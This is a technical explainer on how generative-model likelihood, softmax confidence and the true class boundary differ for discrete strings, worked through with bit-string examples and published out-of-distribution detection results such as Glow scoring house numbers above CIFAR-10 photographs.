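# Likelihood, Classifier Confidence and the True Class Boundary in Discrete Data

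## What do likelihood, confidence and the true class boundary mean for strings?

A string is a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as words in a text, bases in a genome, amino acids in a protein or bits in a file. A generative model assigns a string a probability, called its likelihood. A classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and the largest of these is its confidence. The true class boundary separates strings that belong to a class from those that don't, for example true sentences from false ones, or proteins that work from those that don't. A rule, a laboratory assay or an expert's judgement sets this boundary independently of any model, so neither likelihood nor confidence determines whether a string belongs to the class.

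*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that the language model LLaMA-2-70B ranked "France" as the most probable country after the words "The city of Paris is not in". The false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France" therefore had a higher likelihood than the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Japan". A decent classifier that sorts sentences into geography, sport and cooking would label the false sentence as geography with high confidence, and that label would be correct even though the sentence is false.

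The Paris example fits a wider pattern. Across negated statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.63 between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model gave it. For negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was −0.89. Without "not", the same statements gave +0.85 and +0.95, so a test on plain sentences alone would have made the model's probability look like a fairly good truth detector. Newer models may do better on these sentences, but natural text itself mixes truth up with other properties. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and frequency among them, and its experiments use an artificial corpus to separate them from truth.

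### The space of strings

An alphabet of A symbols gives A to the power L strings of length L. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. The 20 standard amino acids can form about 10¹³⁰ chains of length 100.

Any training set contains only a tiny fraction of these possible strings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, mention text collections of 5 trillion tokens. Even if every 20-token stretch of such a collection were different, it would contain only about one in 10⁸¹ of the possible strings. Most of the missing strings are gibberish, but by no means all. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give useful counts of entire sentences, because people keep inventing new ones. A model must therefore score any new string by generalising from other strings.

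How far the model has to generalise depends on how one measures distance. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. GATTACA and ATTACAG have a Hamming distance of 6 but an edit distance of only 2, because deleting the G at the front of the first string and adding one at the end gives the second. A string is far from the data when even the nearest training string is many edits away. Nearly all strings are far from any realistic dataset. Two random proteins of length 100 agree at five positions on average.

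Neither distance measures meaning. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" differ by one inserted word, but the true boundary runs between them. Linguists call two strings a minimal pair when they differ by one small change and only one of them is valid. "France is the country where you will find Paris" is many edits away from the first sentence but on the same side of the boundary. A string's distance from the training data therefore does not determine whether it is valid.

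### From next-symbol probabilities to a likelihood

Nobody can store a table of 10⁹⁴ probabilities, so generative models assemble the likelihood from smaller pieces. An autoregressive model works from left to right. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, given the symbols so far, and the chain rule of probability multiplies the relevant ones together:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

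Suppose all strings are three DNA bases long and the string is GAT. The model gives G a probability of 1/2 as the first base, A a probability of 1/4 after G, and T a probability of 1/8 after GA. The likelihood is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, or about 0.016. In practice people add logarithms, since a long product of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. The natural logarithm of 1/64 is −4.16, so the log-likelihood is −4.16 nats. (A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72.)

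Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per symbol. Here the average is 4.16 / 3 = 1.386, and its exponential is 4. A model that gave the four bases equal probability would also have a perplexity of 4, so this model did no better than chance on this string, despite its good start. Perplexity is useful because raw likelihood can never rise as a string grows, since each new symbol multiplies it by at most one.

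Jurafsky and Martin give an example from 9,332 questions that people asked a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. Their model predicts each word from the one before it. It gives "i want english food" a likelihood of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, about 0.000031. The last factor is the probability of an end symbol. Without this symbol, the probabilities would add up to one for each string length separately, but a single distribution needs them to add up to one over all lengths together. In the same collection, "to" never follows "lunch", so a model that relied on the raw counts would give a likelihood of zero to "we would like lunch to start at noon", which is good English.

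A string's likelihood is the probability of drawing exactly that string, so it is a probability mass rather than a density. Even ordinary strings have tiny likelihoods, so a likelihood is informative only when compared with others. The most probable string need not resemble a usual sample, because almost all samples fall in the typical set, the strings whose log-likelihood is close to the average.

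### From logits to confidence

A classifier starts from a list of labels that somebody has fixed in advance. For each label it computes a real number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If the topic classifier gives the Paris sentence logits of 4 for geography, 1 for sport and 0 for cooking, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. The classifier's confidence is the probability for geography, 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

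With two labels, the classifier computes a single logit z and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review that calls the film "hokey" but the cast "great". Their classifier weights the counts of positive words, negative words and a few other features to get z = 0.833. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.70 to positive and 0.30 to negative. The classifier's own decision boundary lies where the probability is 0.5, so it labels the review positive.

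A classifier's probabilities add up to one over its labels, whatever the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier may well assign high confidence to one label if the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

Bayes' rule connects the two scores:

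p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the share of class y in the source, p(x | y) is the probability of the string among strings of that class, and p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) · p(y) over all classes. Suppose half of all sentences are about geography and half about sport, and one sentence has probability 9 × 10⁻¹² among geography sentences and 1 × 10⁻¹² among sport sentences. Then p(x) is 5 × 10⁻¹², and the probability that the sentence is about geography is 4.5 × 10⁻¹² divided by 5 × 10⁻¹², which is 0.9. Dividing by p(x) removes the effect of how rare the sentence is overall and leaves only the comparison between the labels.

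Likelihood, softmax confidence and the true class boundary concern three different questions. A model's likelihood estimates how probable a string is under the source of the training data. Softmax confidence bears only on which of the known labels fits the string best. The true class boundary determines whether the string in fact belongs to the class, and to find that out, somebody has to look at a map, run the assay or ask an expert.

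### The true boundary and the Bayes-optimal boundary

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines the true class boundary by set membership. It splits a set of plausible strings into valid strings and errors, without using any model's probabilities. Some of these boundaries follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as the spelling that separates "Greetings" from "Greatings". Whether a sentence gives the correct number of Ds in LADDER also follows a simple rule, though some models still get such counts wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the form of the sentence doesn't show which is right.

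Whether a perfect classifier must draw this boundary correctly depends on what "perfect" means. For a yes-or-no label, let η(x) be the probability of "yes" given the input x, under the distribution that produces the data. The Bayes classifier outputs "yes" wherever η(x) is at least 1/2, and no other rule has a lower expected error rate on that distribution. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts from this standard result. The Bayes-optimal boundary separates the classifier's "yes" and "no" regions, and it can move when the data distribution changes, even if every fact in the world stays the same.

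Suppose a classifier for true and false sentences can detect only whether a city appears with its own country, so it cannot detect the word "not". In one corpus, 90 of every 100 such sentences are plain ("Paris is in France") and 10 are negated ("Paris is not in France"). The best possible rule is to call them all true, which makes 10 errors. In a second corpus the proportions are reversed, and the best possible rule is to call them all false. Both rules are Bayes-optimal given what the classifier can detect, even though "Paris is in France" is true in both corpora.

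A classifier that reads the whole string avoids this problem because its input includes the "not". If the labels are also correct, its Bayes-optimal boundary agrees with the true one on every string that the source can produce. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this agreement part of its definition of a "ground-truth classifier", which represents how a human would sort the inputs and must choose the more probable label wherever the source produces data. Unlike the Bayes classifier, the ground-truth classifier has an extra label for nonsense and also covers inputs that the source never produces. The book's example is a photograph of a panda with faint noise added. No camera took that picture, but a person still sees a panda. A similar example for strings is "The ctiy of Prais is in Farnce", which may appear in no corpus but which most readers would still call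 true.

One way to define the true label without a human judge is to take the label with the highest p(y | x) under the data distribution. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) does this, but only for inputs with p(x) > 0, because p(y | x) is undefined elsewhere. This restriction may exclude many of the strings one would most like to check, such as a newly designed protein, because the original source may never produce them. The definition can also give the wrong label where p(x) > 0. If most annotators share a misconception and mark a false sentence as true, the Bayes classifier for their annotations also marks it as true, and a test set labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the error.

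### Strings from another source

Roughly, a string is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data. There is "little consensus" on a formal definition, according to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), so a claim about OOD strings is unclear unless it names both sources. Li and colleagues separate covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but keep their labels, from semantic shift, in which some inputs belong to classes missing from the label list. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, restaurant reviews would be a covariate shift and tax forms a semantic shift.

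Being OOD is different from being invalid or having a low likelihood. Web text contains many false sentences, so a false sentence can be in-distribution, and a true sentence can come from a source absent from the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from the other source are proportional to p(x | other source) / p(x | training source), and the likelihood under the training source is only the denominator of this ratio.

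Confidence does not give the ratio either. Li and colleagues used a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI. They then set a threshold on its uncertainty that let 95% of Multi-NLI examples pass as familiar. More than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets, also passed, so the threshold was no use for detecting that an example came from a different dataset. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so a confident answer on SNLI may still be correct, which is enough for a user who only wants the right label.

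The usual measure of such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose the score is the average negative log-likelihood per symbol and OOD strings are the positives. If three OOD strings score 5.1, 3.8 and 2.9, and three familiar strings score 3.2, 2.5 and 2.0, the OOD string scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 2.9 against 3.2), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs as unfamiliar with an image classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The score was the distance between a picture's internal features and those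 of the training pictures. Dogs and cats overlapped heavily in those features because the classifier had not been trained to tell them apart.

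## Can likelihood and confidence disagree when the model is exactly right?

Likelihood and confidence can rank the same strings in opposite orders even when the model is exactly right, meaning that it gives every string the probability with which its source produces it and every label the probability given by Bayes' rule. The disagreement follows from simple arithmetic, not from training errors or small datasets, and can be checked by hand using strings of bits.

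### A sum and a ratio

Take two classes, A and B. Write a for p(x | A) · p(A) and b for p(x | B) · p(B). Then:

p(x) = a + b

p(A | x) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + b/a)

The likelihood p(x) is the sum of a and b, while the confidence depends only on their ratio. If a and b both shrink by a factor of a thousand, so does the likelihood, but the confidence stays the same. If b loses exactly what a gains, the confidence changes without any change in the likelihood. Any sum can occur with any ratio, so neither a string's likelihood nor its confidence determines the other.

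The sentence in the earlier Bayes' rule example had a likelihood of 5 × 10⁻¹² and a confidence of 0.9. A similar sentence with a rare place name might have a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ among geography sentences and 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ among sport sentences. Its confidence is also 0.9, but it is a thousand times less likely than the original sentence. A sentence about a stadium's location might have a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² in both classes. It is as likely as the original sentence, but its confidence is 0.5.

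A classifier's logits can be split the same way, into likelihood and confidence. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) treats the sum of the exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised p(x), and *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) does this for text classifiers. Subtracting 10 from every logit then lowers ln p(x) by 10 nats and leaves the confidence unchanged. Ordinary classifier training depends only on the softmax output, so it doesn't push the sum towards the real probability of the input. The sum has to be trained as a likelihood before it can be used as one.

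### The most probable string almost never appears

Imagine a source that picks class A or class B with equal probability and then writes 100 bits. In class A each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and in class B with probability 0.4. These are the class bits. The model knows all of these numbers, so it is exact. For a string with k ones,

ln p(x | A) = k · ln 0.6 + (100 − k) · ln 0.4

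ln [p(x | A) / p(x | B)] = (2k − 100) · ln 1.5

Class A strings have 60 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. A string with exactly 60 ones has a log-likelihood under class A of 60 × (−0.511) + 40 × (−0.916), which is −67.3 nats. The log of the ratio is 20 × 0.405 = 8.1, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−8.1)) = 0.9997. (The overall ln p(x) is −68.0, because the source picks class A only half the time and class B adds almost nothing.)

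The string of 100 ones has a log-likelihood of −51.1 nats under class A, and its confidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. No string has a higher likelihood or confidence, and only its mirror image in class B, the string of 100 zeros, equals it. Yet class A produces the all-ones string with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so drawing it would take nearly half a million years on average at a billion class A strings per second.

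This happens because there is only one all-ones string. It is about 11 million times more probable than any particular string with 60 ones, but there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ strings with 60 ones, and together they make up 8.1% of everything class A produces. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes the general point that the most likely string need not have the most likely value of an attribute. Here the attribute is the number of ones, which is most likely to be 60, although the most likely string has 100.

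Statisticians call the most probable outcome the mode. The outcomes that a source usually produces lie in its typical set instead. To define this set, let H be the source's entropy per symbol, which is the average of −ln p per symbol over the strings it produces. A string x of length N belongs to the typical set if

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) · ln p(x) ≤ H + ε

for some small margin ε. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, quote the standard theorem: for independent draws from one distribution, the typical set has a probability above 1 − ε once N is large enough. This follows from the law of large numbers, since ln p(x) is then a sum of many independent terms and its average settles near its expected value.

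In class A, H is 0.673 nats per bit. With a margin just above 0.04, the typical set consists of the strings with 50 to 70 ones, which make up about 97% of class A's output. The all-ones string falls outside this set because its −ln p is only 0.511 nats per bit. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) notes that a typical set with a small margin leaves out the most probable sequence unless the distribution is uniform. For long strings, the typical set contains roughly 2ᴺᴴ strings when H is in bits, according to *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial on data compression. For class A, this is about 2⁹⁷, or 1.7 × 10²⁹, strings.

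The all-ones string also stops being the most probable outcome if we describe each string only by its number of ones. Under class A, the count 60 then has probability 0.081, while the count 100, which only the all-ones string produces, has probability 6.5 × 10⁻²³ and is one of the least probable. The confidence doesn't change, because the number of strings with k ones is the same for both classes and cancels in the ratio.

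Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make this dependence on description their main argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They prove that, for continuous data, a reversible change of coordinates can give each point almost any density, so even a perfect model's density does not determine which points are abnormal. Their proof doesn't apply directly to strings, because renaming every string leaves the probabilities unchanged. But they point out that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same, for example through tokenization, and that this decision changes the probabilities.

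### Background bits dominate the likelihood

We now add 900 background bits to each string. Each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 in both classes, so it carries no information about the class. The model assigns these bits their correct probabilities and remains exact.

A typical background has 810 ones and contributes −292.6 nats to the log-likelihood. Replacing it with fair coin flips gives about 450 ones and a contribution of −1,083.6 nats, so the log-likelihood falls by 791 nats. Replacing it with 900 ones gives a contribution of −94.8 nats, so the log-likelihood rises by 198 nats. The confidence doesn't change in either case, because p(x | A) and p(x | B) contain the same background factor, which cancels in their ratio.

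*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses a coin with the same bias to distinguish the most likely sequence from a typical one. Heads is the best guess for every toss, but a long run of only heads is very unlikely. For these 900 bits, the probability of such a run is about 7 × 10⁻⁴².

By contrast, moving from 60 to 50 ones among the class bits lowers the confidence from 0.9997 to 0.5 but lowers the log-likelihood under class A by only 4.1 nats. The drop in ln p(x) is even smaller, 3.4 nats, because class B now contributes as much as class A.

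| Ones among the 100 class bits | Ones among the 900 background bits | ln p(x), in nats | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 810 (usual) | −360.6 | 0.9997 |
| 60 | 450 (coin flips) | −1,151.6 | 0.9997 |
| 60 | 900 (all ones) | −162.8 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 810 (usual) | −363.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 900 (all ones) | −166.2 | 0.5 |

The string in the last row could equally well come from either class, and it is e¹⁹⁴ times more probable than the usual string in the top row. The string with the coin-flip background looks nothing like the source's output, but the classifier's confidence is as high for it as for a usual string.

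The likelihood is also a poor guide to which strings are ambiguous. The number of background ones has a standard deviation of 9 across strings, and each one changes the log-likelihood by 2.2 nats, so the log-likelihood varies by about 20 nats for reasons unrelated to the class. Two extra background ones change it at least as much as losing ten class ones does. Using low likelihood to pick out strings with 50 class ones from strings with 60 would give an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

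*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar imbalance in images. It shows that a model that ignores the class entirely loses at most ln C nats per example on average, where C is the number of equally common classes. With ten classes, that is 2.3 nats, while an image's log-likelihood is in the thousands. By the paper's formula, a log-likelihood 13.8 nats higher than that of every other class is enough for a confidence of 0.99999.

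They also trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A plain class-conditional model classified 56.8% of the photographs correctly and used 3.47 bits per pixel value to encode them. Adding a classification term to the training objective raised accuracy to 83.2%, but also raised the encoding length to 3.54 bits per pixel value. So the model with the better likelihood was a much worse classifier. These trained models had errors, but the bound of ln C applies to exact models too.

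### A rule that costs 0.69 nats

So far the strings have differed only in probability, and none has been right or wrong. We can introduce a true boundary by adding a check bit to the end of each string. The check bit is 1 if the first 1,000 bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A string is valid if its check bit follows this rule, and the source produces only valid strings.

Suppose the model treats all 1,001 bits as independent once the class is known. Its probabilities for the first 1,000 bits are still correct. With so many random bits, an odd or even number of ones is almost equally likely, so the best probability it can assign to each value of the check bit is 1/2. This model is no longer exact, unlike the models for the class bits and the background bits.

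An exact model would predict the check bit from the other bits with certainty, so its loss on that bit would be zero nats. The independent model's loss on it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its average loss per class A string is therefore 360.6 nats instead of 359.9, about 0.2% more, and its perplexity is 1.4336 instead of 1.4326. Yet half of the strings it generates are invalid, because it samples the check bit independently of the other bits.

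Confidence can't be used to detect a wrong check bit either, because the bit has probability 1/2 in both classes and cancels in the ratio. Under this model, a valid string and the same string with the wrong check bit have the same likelihood and the same confidence, so the AUROC for telling such pairs apart would be exactly 0.5.

Other errors make a valid string invalid but raise its likelihood. Suppose a valid string has 60 class ones, and one class 0 is turned into a 1 without updating the check bit. The string becomes invalid, but its likelihood under class A rises by 0.4 nats, and its confidence rises too. Turning a background 0 into a 1 also breaks the rule, and it raises the likelihood by 2.2 nats.

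Here an exact model's likelihood would separate valid from invalid strings perfectly, since it would be zero for every invalid string. Confidence still wouldn't help, because it would be unchanged for valid strings and undefined for invalid ones, where Bayes' rule would give 0/0.

With more rules of this kind, the loss of validity grows much faster than the loss of likelihood. Suppose there are ten check bits, each giving the parity of a different large group of the original bits. The independent model then has 6.9 extra nats of negative log-likelihood, about 2% of its total, but only one in 1,024 of the strings it generates satisfies all ten rules.

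### Without independent bits or a known rule

The example assumes that the bits are independent given the class, apart from the check bit, and that somebody knows the rule for validity. Natural strings rarely satisfy these assumptions, but the argument about sums and ratios doesn't depend on them because it uses only Bayes' rule.

The difference between the mode and a typical sample also holds for most long strings, but proving it takes a different theorem. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that the classical definition of the typical set requires a source whose statistics stay the same along the string and can be estimated from any single long sample. Most neural language models don't meet these conditions. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version that doesn't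 need them, provided that no token the model can produce has a probability below some fixed minimum. In a long text generated by the model, the average negative log-likelihood per token approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) emphasise in *LLM Probability Concentration* that this theorem gives each text its own target. Typical texts therefore need not all have the same log-likelihood. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good text. Mudireddy and colleagues report that very long samples from their models could be repetitive and ungrammatical and still behave as the theorem predicts.

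They also found a real counterpart to the all-ones string. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gave the tokens in an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* an average probability of about 99%, evidently because it had memorised the book. The excerpt's likelihood was improbably high even relative to the entropies of the model's next-token predictions. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37, so a random sample would probably depart from the book within the first hundred tokens.

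A model's most probable sequence can also be its usual output when the next symbol is nearly certain at every position. If the top token has a probability of 0.999 at each of 100 steps, the model produces that exact sequence in about 90% of draws. Instruction-tuned models come closer to this case. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, such tuning cut the effective number of next-token choices by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. For these models, the most probable answer to a short factual question may well be the usual one, but over a long story, even small amounts of choice per token add up.

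An exact model's mode, its most probable output, can also be invalid even when nearly all of its samples are valid. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a dataset that replaces the abstract with one of ten bad outputs at some small rate. Each good abstract has such a low probability that a bad output becomes the mode once the rate exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. At a rate of one in a trillion, an exact model of this dataset would almost never produce a bad output, but its mode would be bad. If a sentence had only 20 good translations, the rate would have to exceed one third for a bad output to become the mode.

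They also describe the reverse case, in which all good 100-word stories are equally likely and each word is misspelled with probability 1/10. A sample has ten misspellings on average and has none with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, but the most probable story has no misspellings. So a typical sample is more likely to be valid than the mode when a few errors recur in identical form, and the mode is more likely to be valid when there are many different errors.

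Meister and colleagues suggest that people prefer text with a log-likelihood near the model's average. For stories from the language model GPT-2, human raters gave higher average scores to texts within one standard deviation of that average than to texts further away. This fits the idea that a story model's most likely text is a poor story. But the ratings concern fluency and naturalness, so they provide little evidence about whether a text is true.

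The background bits left the confidence unchanged because they had the same distribution in both classes. In natural data the background often differs a little between classes. If positive film reviews in a collection tend to be longer than negative ones, length is evidence for the label there, and an exact classifier will use it. A change in length can then change both the likelihood and the confidence. The class label's share of the likelihood is small even when the background differs between classes, because knowing which of C classes a string belongs to raises its log-likelihood by at most ln C nats on average, however the symbols depend on each other.

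Parity is an unusually hard rule to detect, because a small group of the other bits gives practically no information about the check bit. Many rules of language are easier to detect. For example, whether a verb should be singular or plural often depends on one or two nearby words, so a model that learns only short-range patterns can still choose the right form most of the time.

A model's loss of likelihood also limits how much validity it can lose, whatever rule defines validity. Suppose a source produces only valid strings, and a model's average log-likelihood on them is d nats per string below the exact model's. Then at least a share e⁻ᵈ of the model's own samples is valid. The independent model reaches this limit exactly, since its d is ln 2 and half of its strings are valid. Because d covers the whole string, a shortfall of 0.01 nats per token over a thousand tokens makes d 10, which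 guarantees only one valid text in 22,000. For natural language, nobody knows the exact model's log-likelihood, so nobody can calculate d, and the only way to find the share of valid texts is to have people check a sample.

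## Why do trained models give high likelihood to strings unlike their data?

Trained models sometimes give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than the data they learned from. The best-known evidence comes from pictures, which can also be treated as strings. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a string of 3,072 symbols, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel, with whole-number values from 0 to 255. In the bit-string example, even an exact model gave its highest likelihood to a string that it almost never produced. A trained model also has errors, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem would remain without those errors.

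### House numbers above the training photographs

A 1994 proposal was to train a generative model alongside a classifier and refuse any input whose likelihood was too low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on three kinds of model. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps. PixelCNN is autoregressive and predicts one pixel value after another. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a short list of hidden numbers.

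They trained each model on one image collection and scored images from another. The table gives their results for Glow in bits per pixel value, which is the average negative base-2 log-likelihood per symbol. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Scored images | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
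| CIFAR-10 | one plain grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random pixels | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The gap of 1.075 bits between the photographs and the house numbers applies to each of an image's 3,072 values, so the average house-number image has a log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than the average held-out photograph. A few odd images can't explain this, because the whole distribution of house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihood. A detector that flags low-likelihood images would therefore do worse than guessing at picking out the house numbers.

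Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave both house numbers and CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than ImageNet images. But the effect did not appear when the datasets were swapped, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than house numbers.

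The problem also occurs with discrete data. Glow treats pixel values as continuous and outputs a density, but the PixelCNN and the VAE in these experiments assigned a probability to each possible pixel value, as a language model does for tokens, and they failed on the same pairs.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, but this changed almost nothing. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, since house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

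They attribute this to how much the images vary. They approximated a simplified Glow's log-density by a curve around the average image. If the curve bends downwards and two collections have about the same average, the collection that varies less gets the higher likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 fit this description. SVHN had lower variance in all three colour channels. In the first channel, the variance summed over pixel positions was 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. The approximation also predicts that moving every pixel closer to middle grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it did in their experiments, for both photographs and house numbers.

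### High likelihood outside the typical set

The model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate a house number. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues took this as a sign that the high likelihoods it gives house numbers might not be mistakes. A single house number can be more probable than a single photograph, but there are so few house numbers that the model almost never generates one. House numbers would then lie outside the typical set, like the string of 100 ones.

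They turned this idea into a test that takes a batch of M images at a time. It first averages −ln p over the training images to estimate the model's entropy. It then draws many random batches of M images from a held-out set and records how far each batch's average is from the training average. The threshold is the distance that 99% of these batches stay within. The test flags a new batch if its average is further away than that, whether its likelihood is too low or too high.

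| Model and training images | New images | Batches of 2 flagged | Batches of 10 flagged | Batches of 25 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (printed letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

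The test raised false alarms on 1% to 5% of familiar batches, so the last row is no better than chance. In that row, the likelihoods of the letters and the clothes overlapped almost perfectly. The same happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA. CIFAR-10 images had an average log-likelihood even closer to the training average than held-out faces did, so no threshold could have separated the CIFAR-10 images from the faces. The test also works much better with ten images than with two, which is a problem for anyone who has to accept or reject strings one by one.

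Nalisnick and colleagues first estimated the entropy from images that the model generated, but their test worked markedly better when they used the training images instead. The two estimates should agree for an exact model and large samples, so this suggests that the models weren't exact.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. They consider long strings of bits in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.75. The typical set contains the strings with close to 75% ones and excludes the all-ones string. Replacing one of the typical strings with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. If strings outside the typical set are called unfamiliar because the set is small and highly probable, the new set is the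 better choice.

This objection seems right about the definition. Mathematically, the all-ones string is no stranger than any other single string. It stands out to people because it belongs to a small group of very regular strings. Someone who worries about such groups has a reason to use the typical set, but that reason depends on what they expect the unfamiliar strings to look like.

### The entropy term

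Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the failure by splitting the average log-likelihood into two terms. Suppose a model p scores strings y from some source Q, which produces y with probability q(y). For every such string,

ln p(y) = ln q(y) − ln [q(y) / p(y)]

Now average both sides over the strings that Q produces. The average of ln q(y) is −H(Q), where H(Q) is the source's entropy, here per string and not per symbol. The average of ln [q(y) / p(y)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖p), which is zero if p matches Q exactly and positive otherwise. So

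average of ln p(y) = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

The divergence measures how badly the model fits the source, and this is the part one would want an alarm to depend on. The entropy has nothing to do with the model. It measures how varied the source's strings are. If P is the training source, the likelihood ranks Q above P on average whenever

H(Q) + KL(Q‖p) < H(P) + KL(P‖p)

This can happen even with an exact model, for which KL(P‖p) is zero, if Q is much less varied than P. The derivation holds for probability masses as well as densities, so it applies to strings of 100 DNA bases. Suppose the training source generates each base independently, A with probability 0.7 and C, G and T with probability 0.1 each, and the model is exact.

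| Source of the strings | Entropy, in nats | Divergence from the model, in nats | Average −ln p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | 94.0 | 0 | 94.0 |
| All four bases equally often | 138.6 | 43.0 | 181.6 |
| A 95% of the time, the rest equally often | 25.3 | 20.1 | 45.4 |
| A 70% of the time, T 30% | 61.1 | 33.0 | 94.0 |

An alarm for low likelihood detects the source with equal bases but fails badly for the source that produces mostly A. That source is 20.1 nats away from the model, but its low entropy more than makes up for this, and the log-likelihood of its strings is on average 48.6 nats higher than that of the training strings. Since an average could hide a lot of overlap, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean. With these numbers, it guarantees that a random A-rich string has a higher likelihood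 than a random training string at least 95% of the time.

The last row is a problem for the typicality test. A source that produces only A and T has a different entropy and a different divergence, but the two add up to the same 94.0 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn of such cases, because the test accounts for the training data's entropy but not the new data's.

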